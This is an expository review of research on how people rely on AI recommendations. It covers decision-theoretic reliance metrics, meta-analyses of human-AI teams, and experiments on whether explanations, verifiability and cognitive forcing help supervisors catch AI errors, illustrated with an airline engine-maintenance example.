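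### The best decision available

All of these measures judge decisions in hindsight. If a supervisor follows a recommendation that had a 90% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though following it was sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024; not the Guo of the DeepSeek paper) instead compares people with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

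The ideal decision maker sees the case, the person's own first decision and the machine's recommendation, and chooses which of the two to follow. They know how often each is right in cases of that kind, but not the answer to the case at hand. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when the two differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

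Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the machine's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is the person's first decision. The selective supervisor's first decision differed from the machine's recommendation in 34 cases, and the final decision followed the machine in 16 of them, so $\gamma$ is 47%.

Suppose 16 of the 34 disagreements involve engines with old sensors, and the machine is right in all 16. The other 18 involve new sensors, and the supervisor's first decision is right in 14 of them. The best rule is to follow the machine when the sensor is old and keep the first decision when it is new. This rule gets 30 of the 34 disagreements right. Both were right from the start in another 60 cases, so the ideal decision maker gets 90 right in total.

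Guo and colleagues use four scores:

- $R_\varnothing$ is the score from always following the better of the two sources. The machine alone gets 80 right and the supervisor alone 74, so this baseline is 80.
- $R$ is the ideal decision maker's score, which is 90.
- $B$ is the score people actually achieve, which is 86 for the selective supervisor.
- $R^m$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the machine exactly as often as the real person does.

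They then split the shortfall into two parts, each as a share of the possible gain $R - R_\varnothing$:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

The ideal decision maker also follows the machine in 16 of the 34 disagreements, so $R^m$ equals $R$ and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (90 − 86)/10, or 40%. This supervisor follows the machine the right number of times but sometimes in the wrong cases. Another supervisor might always keep their own decision when the sensor is new, as they should, but follow the machine in only 8 of the 16 cases with old sensors. They would get 82 right, with a reliance loss of 80% and no discrimination loss. Telling the second supervisor how accurate the machine is might help them a lot, but the first needs help recognising when the machine is wrong.

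The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021). They had people answer law-school admission test questions with AI advice, and suggested that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone did better than people with its help, and even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from consulting the people. Such an experiment is very unlikely to show people and AI doing better together than either alone.

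The ideal score is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with questions or reviews. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect assumed the ideal decision maker knew which source was right each time. This sets the benchmark too high, and in the engine example it would be 94. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead, but the exact size of a discrimination loss deserves some caution. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit estimates such as an engine's remaining life, where a person may settle on a number in between.

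On this account, an explanation calculated from the case and the recommendation gives the ideal decision maker no new information, because they already know how often the machine is right in such cases. A real supervisor doesn't know this, and an explanation might help them work it out.

Measuring reliance by having people decide before they see the AI's advice can also change how they rely on it. In data from an experiment on predicting re-arrest, Guo and colleagues found that people who decided first had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the advice immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. An airline whose supervisors normally see the recommendation before deciding can't assume that results from the two-step procedure apply to them.

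### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, which is easy to run and doesn't require knowing the right answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system more did follow its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but their questionnaire responses accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether they follow the right advice.

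General attitudes to automation may be an even weaker guide. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of automation failures in one condition, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

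Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour. If a supervisor accepts every recommendation but reports little trust, the cause may be time pressure or the paperwork required for overrides, and more information about the AI's accuracy would probably not change the supervisor's behaviour much.

Researchers don't agree on the behavioural measures either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments measured only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. When a person starts with the wrong answer, receives right advice and switches, this is called appropriate reliance under the first view, correct AI reliance under the second, and "beneficial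 over-reliance" under the third.

Even the same name can refer to different quantities. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of correct initial decisions that became wrong because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. The selective supervisor's overreliance is then 2/34, or 6%, instead of 40%. Their formula for underreliance gives 6/34, or 18%, instead of 7.5%. Under their formulas, this supervisor's main fault is following the machine too little, whereas under the other formulas it is following the machine too much. A reader comparing two experiments therefore has to check the denominator of each measure.

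### Whether participants could have done better

Researchers often conclude that people relied on an AI badly without having given them enough information to do better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. For example, taking an umbrella after reading a forecast of rain is not a mistake just because the day stays dry.

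They illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. A model predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants lose 50 cents for every late flight they book and every punctual one they turn down. Participants know that the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, 80% of its warnings are right and participants should heed them. If only 10 in 100 are late, it correctly warns about 8 of them and wrongly warns about 18 punctual ones, so only 31% of its warnings are right and participants should generally ignore them. Participants also see a confidence score with each prediction, but the instructions don't make clear whether it is the probability that the prediction is right.

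Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine evaluated people's decisions and drew conclusions about flaws in them. Only seven of these gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. For another four, the published description was too vague to tell. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also scored decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

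When participants have enough information but still make an error, researchers can look for its source. Participants may have misunderstood the task, started with wrong beliefs about how often something happens, misread the display, revised their beliefs incorrectly, or chosen badly given what they believed.

Hullman and colleagues defend giving participants complete information, even though supervisors at work rarely have it. They argue that people at work have their own goals and prior knowledge, which an experiment doesn't reproduce by giving vague instructions. Without complete information, a randomised experiment can still show that people decided more accurately with one interface than with another, but not that people with the worse interface were biased or careless. The sample of studies ends in 2021, and later studies may give participants more information.

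The same standard applies to an airline that blames its supervisors for overtrusting the system. Their poor calibration may be the airline's fault if nobody has told them how often the system's groundings and clearances are right, or that the system does worse with new sensors.

### Whether trust is the right target

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it doesn't fit. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was well placed, but "Which path is shorter?" may have been the wrong question. The hiker could also have turned back, waited or called someone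 with more experience.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world decisions, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world decisions, in which some of these are unknown or even the goal is unclear. Calibration needs a correct answer to compare trust with, and large-world decisions often have none. Benk and Sokol want AI systems also to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals and options. They regard Guo and colleagues' framework as sound only for decisions whose structure is already settled. They think Hullman and colleagues are right about vague experiments, but that Hullman and colleagues' standard excludes the decisions that matter most.

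Benk and Sokol concede that it is difficult to judge a decision by its process instead of its outcome, and that few people would call the hiker's choice a success. They don't offer a measure to replace calibration. Their criticism applies only partly to the airline. An engine either has a fault or doesn't, even if mechanics don't always check, and a supervisor needs to know how far to trust the system about that. But the choice to inspect the engine tonight, at the next stop or at the main base also depends on how much a delay matters, so the supervisor could trust the system exactly as much as it deserves and still choose badly.

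## What explanations add to a bare recommendation

A supervisor who knows that the engine system is right 80 times in 100 still doesn't know which 20 recommendations are wrong. Explanations are supposed to help with this. The argument that they calibrate trust case by case has four premises:

1. The explanation looks different when the machine is wrong.
2. The supervisor reads it.
3. The supervisor can recognise the difference.
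4. The supervisor acts on it, by overriding the wrong recommendation and choosing the right option instead.

An explanation helps the supervisor catch an error only if every premise holds, so small failure rates compound. Suppose the supervisor would otherwise accept everything, and each premise holds in three-quarters of the cases where the ones before it hold. The supervisor then catches about six of the 20 errors (20 × 0.75⁴). If the explanation also looks odd for 8 of the 80 right recommendations, the supervisor wrongly overrides about three of those (8 × 0.75³). Right decisions rise only from 80 to 83.

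The argument leaves out the harm an explanation can do. A supervisor who would have overridden a wrong recommendation may accept it after reading a convincing reason for it.

Many experiments compare only the accuracy of decisions with and without explanations. If they find no improvement, they can't show which premise failed.

### DARPA's programme

From May 2017 to 2021, DARPA tried to build systems whose explanations would work in this way. It had formulated the programme in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective co-written by DARPA officials. Gunning (2016) presented the plan to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

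DARPA's explainable AI program aimed for appropriate trust rather than more trust. A diagram in Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* shows a user of existing AI asking "When can I trust you?" and a user of explainable AI thinking "I know when to trust you". One intended user was an intelligence analyst who, much like the airline's supervisor, has to decide which recommendations to pursue from software that often raises false alarms.

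Eleven teams built explainable systems, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The evaluation plan had four conditions: people would use a new system with explanations, with partial explanations or with none, or a conventional system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates what the explanations add. Comparing it with the conventional system shows whether developers lost anything by making the model explainable. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether their trust was appropriate. Letting users correct the system's errors counted as "extra credit".

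In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, Turek reports that the user studies had 12,700 participants. Researchers guided 1,900 of them, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example on a website for paid online tasks. Turek concludes that people prefer systems that explain their decisions, that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting explanations can make performance worse. Turek also concludes that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, as the four-premise argument predicts.

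These conclusions are hard to check. Turek gives no effect sizes and doesn't say how many participants or studies support each conclusion. "Helpful" could mean better decisions or higher user ratings. Turek cites only one report on the user studies, from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

Turek reports that radiologists who saw explanations based on examples could predict an algorithm's answer about a collapsed lung better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the algorithm, but not necessarily how to tell whether its answer was right.

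MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that researchers in explainable AI often fail to test with people whether their methods work as intended. DARPA, however, required tests with users.

### When the AI is no better than its users

Several early experiments found that people decided more accurately when an AI's recommendations came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone in these experiments was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one experiment on detecting fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%.

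If the AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their decisions, even an empty but persuasive explanation that leaves them no better at spotting errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition.

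| Task | Items | People alone (pilot tests) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| Law-school admission questions with four options | 20 | 67% | 65% |

Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the law-school questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences that a researcher wrote with the help of a preparation book. Participants learned the right answer after each item and earned more for accuracy. On the reviews, the largest bonuses required more than 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn one by copying the AI.

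People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but no form of explanation significantly improved on showing just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted evidence for the recommended answer.

On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

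The experiment gives evidence on three of the premises. The first is that explanations look different when the AI is wrong, which was doubtful from the start. In one case, the AI wrongly classified a book review as positive and highlighted its most positive sentence. That sentence was positive, so the explanation looked much like one for a correct answer. For the law-school questions, the researchers deliberately wrote the arguments for wrong options in the same tone and at about the same length as those for right ones. The results might be better for a system whose explanations become incoherent when it makes a mistake.

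On the second premise, Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the text. The true figures could be higher, because participants may not have described everything they did.

"Adaptive" explanations were designed to help with the fourth premise, that supervisors act on the explanation and choose correctly. They gave evidence for the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and for the two likeliest answers when it was less sure. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set on which it was less confident, so general scepticism would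 lose more right answers than it gained. On the law-school questions, a person who rejected a wrong answer still had to choose among three others.

The same figures show why it was hard to improve on the confidence score. The AI made 7 of its 8 errors on the 25 reviews it was less confident about and one on the other 25. A participant who saw the score already knew where most of the errors were.

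Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate than showing the confidence score did. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own, so the AI's mistakes were obvious, and many participants said they mostly ignored the AI. This suggests that an explanation is less likely to mislead people who can already judge the case themselves.

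Participants liked some explanations that did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher-chosen adaptive explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. DARPA's finding that people prefer explanations is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve decisions. However, the participants were online workers judging short texts, and experts with more at stake might use explanations differently.

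### A transparent model and its large errors

LIME describes a model from outside and may describe it inaccurately. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a model that served as its own explanation, as Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that added up the effects of an apartment's features. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, and some participants saw the formula while others saw only its output.

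The two-feature version predicted a price by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant. Participants practised on ten apartments whose real prices they then learned. For each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions far too high. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price.

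In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model exactly. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment with 750 people replicated these results with prices closer to the US median.

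The experiments mainly test whether people notice signs of an error and recognise them as such. The formula contained the evidence, and the researchers had used it to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. But the formula was the same for every apartment, so it did not single out any prediction as suspicious. To spot an error, a participant had to notice the odd layout and connect it with the large weight on bathrooms.

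Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting its errors than those who didn't. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which helped them correct the price. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but it made no significant difference when there was one.

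Another possible reason for the first two results is that people who understood the formula, and so could guess the model's inflated prediction, stuck too closely to that guess when they gave their own estimate. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the harm remained, which supports the idea that the formula was distracting.

These experiments show that a faithful explanation can make errors harder to catch while people are deciding. However, they tested only lay people, with one model and one kind of decision. Participants also received a flat payment, so a bad estimate did not reduce their pay. The results do not count against transparent models in general, since an engineer with an afternoon to study a formula can find weaknesses that a participant with 12 apartments to price will miss.

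### Effects on trust and responsibility

Besides informing people about a case, an explanation can also change how they feel about the system. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers looked separately at cases where wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer and cases where right advice led them to correct a wrong one.

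The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the decision. These attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers, with no comparable effect on switches to right ones. This bears on the fourth premise, because a supervisor who sees a problem in an explanation may still not act on it if the machine seems responsible for the decision. This part of the finding is less certain, however, because the study randomized only who saw explanations, and trust and responsibility could be related to switching for other reasons.

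### The average effect

In a meta-analysis titled *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They tested for human-AI synergy, meaning joint performance better than both the human alone and the machine alone. In another meta-analysis, Haag combined 33 studies to estimate how much of the benefit of AI advice comes from explanations.

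The experiments used different tasks and scales, so both meta-analyses express their results as standardised differences:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with support} - \text{average in the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much individual people's scores vary. Suppose supervisors get 80 of 100 decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations then means five more right decisions, and an effect of 0.1 means one more.

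| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues: human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues: human with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Haag: AI with explanations, against no support | +0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag: AI with explanations, against AI without them | +0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

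AI advice clearly helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, with an effect of 0.46, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

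They found no significant difference between systems that gave explanations and systems that didn't. This comparison is fairly weak evidence because the experiments differed in many other ways. Haag's comparison is better because each study in it had a control group that received AI advice without explanations. In the example above, Haag's estimate of 0.09 means that adding explanations to the advice leads to less than one extra right decision in 100, while AI advice with explanations adds about five compared with no support. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

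Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had randomised participants properly, excluded people afterwards or reported results selectively.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

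The estimate from the most careful studies is not significantly different from zero. Haag calls the middle estimate significant, but its interval includes zero, which is a reason for some caution. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

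None of these figures measures calibration directly. Suppose a supervisor without explanations accepts 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 right decisions. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 78 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, which also makes 80 right decisions. Accuracy is unchanged, but overreliance has risen from 50% to 90%. Bansal and colleagues could detect such a change because they analysed right and wrong recommendations separately. Haag notes that accuracy does not capture trust calibration, and many of the original experiments would need a new analysis to show it.

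### Has explanation failed?

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by about 50 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) judge explainable AI by DARPA's aim of helping users trust AI appropriately. They criticize explanations that developers add to complex models afterwards, though they accept that such tools can be useful for finding bugs. They cite a review of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations and few let users interact in the ways that best support understanding.

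Like Rudin, Afroogh and colleagues argue that an added explanation can't fully match a black-box model. They propose that qualified experts instead test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify how well it performs. People could then rely on the system because of its record, without understanding how the system works.

Such tests would give the airline a better estimate of the system's accuracy and might show that it does worse with new sensors. But a supervisor with an aircraft waiting would still have to decide whether today's recommendation is wrong. Certification can replace explanations as a reason to trust a system overall, but it can replace them for judging individual cases only if someone can also check those cases in time. Interpretable models do not clearly solve the problem either, since the apartment formula was entirely faithful and still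 did not help people catch its errors.

Defenders of explanation reply that averages hide the conditions under which it works. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same kind could help in one setting and hinder in another. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies in which people decided, with an AI's help, which mushrooms were safe to pick, and concludes that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust and better decisions. The effect might also depend on whether people learn afterwards which answers were right, a factor later researchers used to reanalyse Vaccaro's data, or on whether users are trained professionals, as in clinical studies.

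Haag's data give this reply only limited support. About half of the variation between results on the effect of adding explanations was beyond what chance would produce, so such conditions could exist. But when Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the average effect was 0.10. The effect on accuracy therefore seems to be small in most of the remaining experiments. There could still be large effects within each experiment, because gains on right recommendations can cancel losses on wrong ones.

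Researchers also have to be careful about identifying favourable conditions after seeing the results. Haag's comparison includes 68 results, so even if explanations never had any effect, about three would look significant by chance. To test a proposed condition, researchers need to vary it in a new experiment, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their warning about unusual apartments. That warning worked by drawing attention to the apartment, and it did not explain how the model had reached its price.

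## When supervisors can tell right recommendations from wrong ones

Supervisors can sometimes catch most of a machine's mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, though they followed some.

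That result is for a whole tool and doesn't identify what made the difference. Researchers have proposed four conditions under which people can tell good advice from bad: checking a recommendation takes little effort, people do check, the display shows when the system is likely to be wrong, and people find out afterwards which decisions were right.

### Recommendations that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the recommendation is correct. Its main example is a system that reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or take the answer on trust. When the system draws its route, the person can follow the line and reject it if it crosses a wall.

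Many problems in computer science are similarly hard to solve but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous number of steps, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

The explanation also has to fit the question. If the system recommends the nearest of three exits and draws only the route to it, the person can confirm that the route works but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that this drawing wouldn't help, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't show that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

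In the engine example, the system might mark a crack on a photograph of a blade and recommend grounding the aircraft. A mechanic can look at the blade, and if the crack is there, the recommendation is right. A vibration reading is less useful, because a supervisor can confirm that the engine vibrates without knowing whether it has a fault. A recommendation to clear the aircraft is the hardest to verify, since no single observation proves that an engine has no fault anywhere.

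Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people helped by the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the recommendation and a confidence score. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld could already see the studies' results when they made these judgments. Predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence.

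Spotting an error doesn't always lead to the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether its answer is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would improve only to 82% (10% + 0.8 × 90%), and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. The airline's supervisor has an easier task because there are only two options.

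In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the role of effort. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

Online participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy in pilot tests. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

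In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis, people also chose the right exit more often. The researchers then gave other participants the same kind of route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". These participants followed wrong suggestions more often than those who saw the highlighting, and about as often as those who saw no explanation. The written route contained the same information but took much more work to check.

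In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. But a system that could detect the illegal step could also have avoided recommending that exit. The other studies also favour explanations, since every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas few explanations at work show mistakes so clearly.

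The layout of a written explanation also affects how easily people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error, and participants had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none.

| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
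|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, but it was among the worst for finding errors and produced the most false alarms. The percentages are rough because each person judged each format only once in this test. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two of the formats. Participants were searching for a faulty step, which differs from deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

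A system can also make the underlying evidence easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers saw an AI's verdict on a factual claim and decided whether to use it or do more research. They could open two source documents on the same screen. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not it gave an explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to outside pages, and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with people checking more when checking takes less effort.

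### Visual puzzles and logic questions

How easily people can check an explanation also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested similar kinds of help on two very different tasks. The participants were science and engineering students who earned money for each right answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer at each stage. The explanation was either a short text written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

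| | Before seeing the AI's answer | After its answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were right both before and after the explanation. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

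The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students on ten difficult puzzles, four of which the AI got wrong. Students without help were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Cohen and colleagues also measured recovery, which is how often students chose the right answer when the AI was wrong. Recovery was 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option and 16.2% for those who read a language model's explanation. The recovery differences among the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), so the experiment doesn't establish that probabilities are better for catching errors.

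The third experiment used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, again with six right AI answers and four wrong ones. Four new groups of 20 students took part.

| What students saw | Accepted right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
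| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language-model explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the AI's answer alone. About 16 of those points came from students accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Persuasion alone can't account for the result, because a student who accepted every answer would have scored only 60%. The students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

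The advantage in accuracy was statistically significant despite the small groups. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, and one may be a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal task. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the question, but someone solving a visual puzzle must translate the words back into shapes. However, the experiments also differed in their AI models and the quality of their explanations, so they can't isolate the reason. The expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, were also verbal but helped much less, so being verbal was not enough on its own.

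This complicates the verifiability theory. Fok and Weld had classified the arguments about Bansal and colleagues' law-school questions as not allowing verification, but a different set of arguments about such questions helped people considerably. Both results fit the theory if the new arguments were easier to check. To test that, researchers would need to measure how long people take to check an explanation, and how often they check it correctly, before using it in a decision experiment.

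### Making people think first

An explanation that is easy to check won't help a supervisor who doesn't check it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each explanation and instead follow or ignore the system based on their general opinion of it. One remedy is cognitive forcing, a rule that makes people think at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose.

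Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

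Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
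| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

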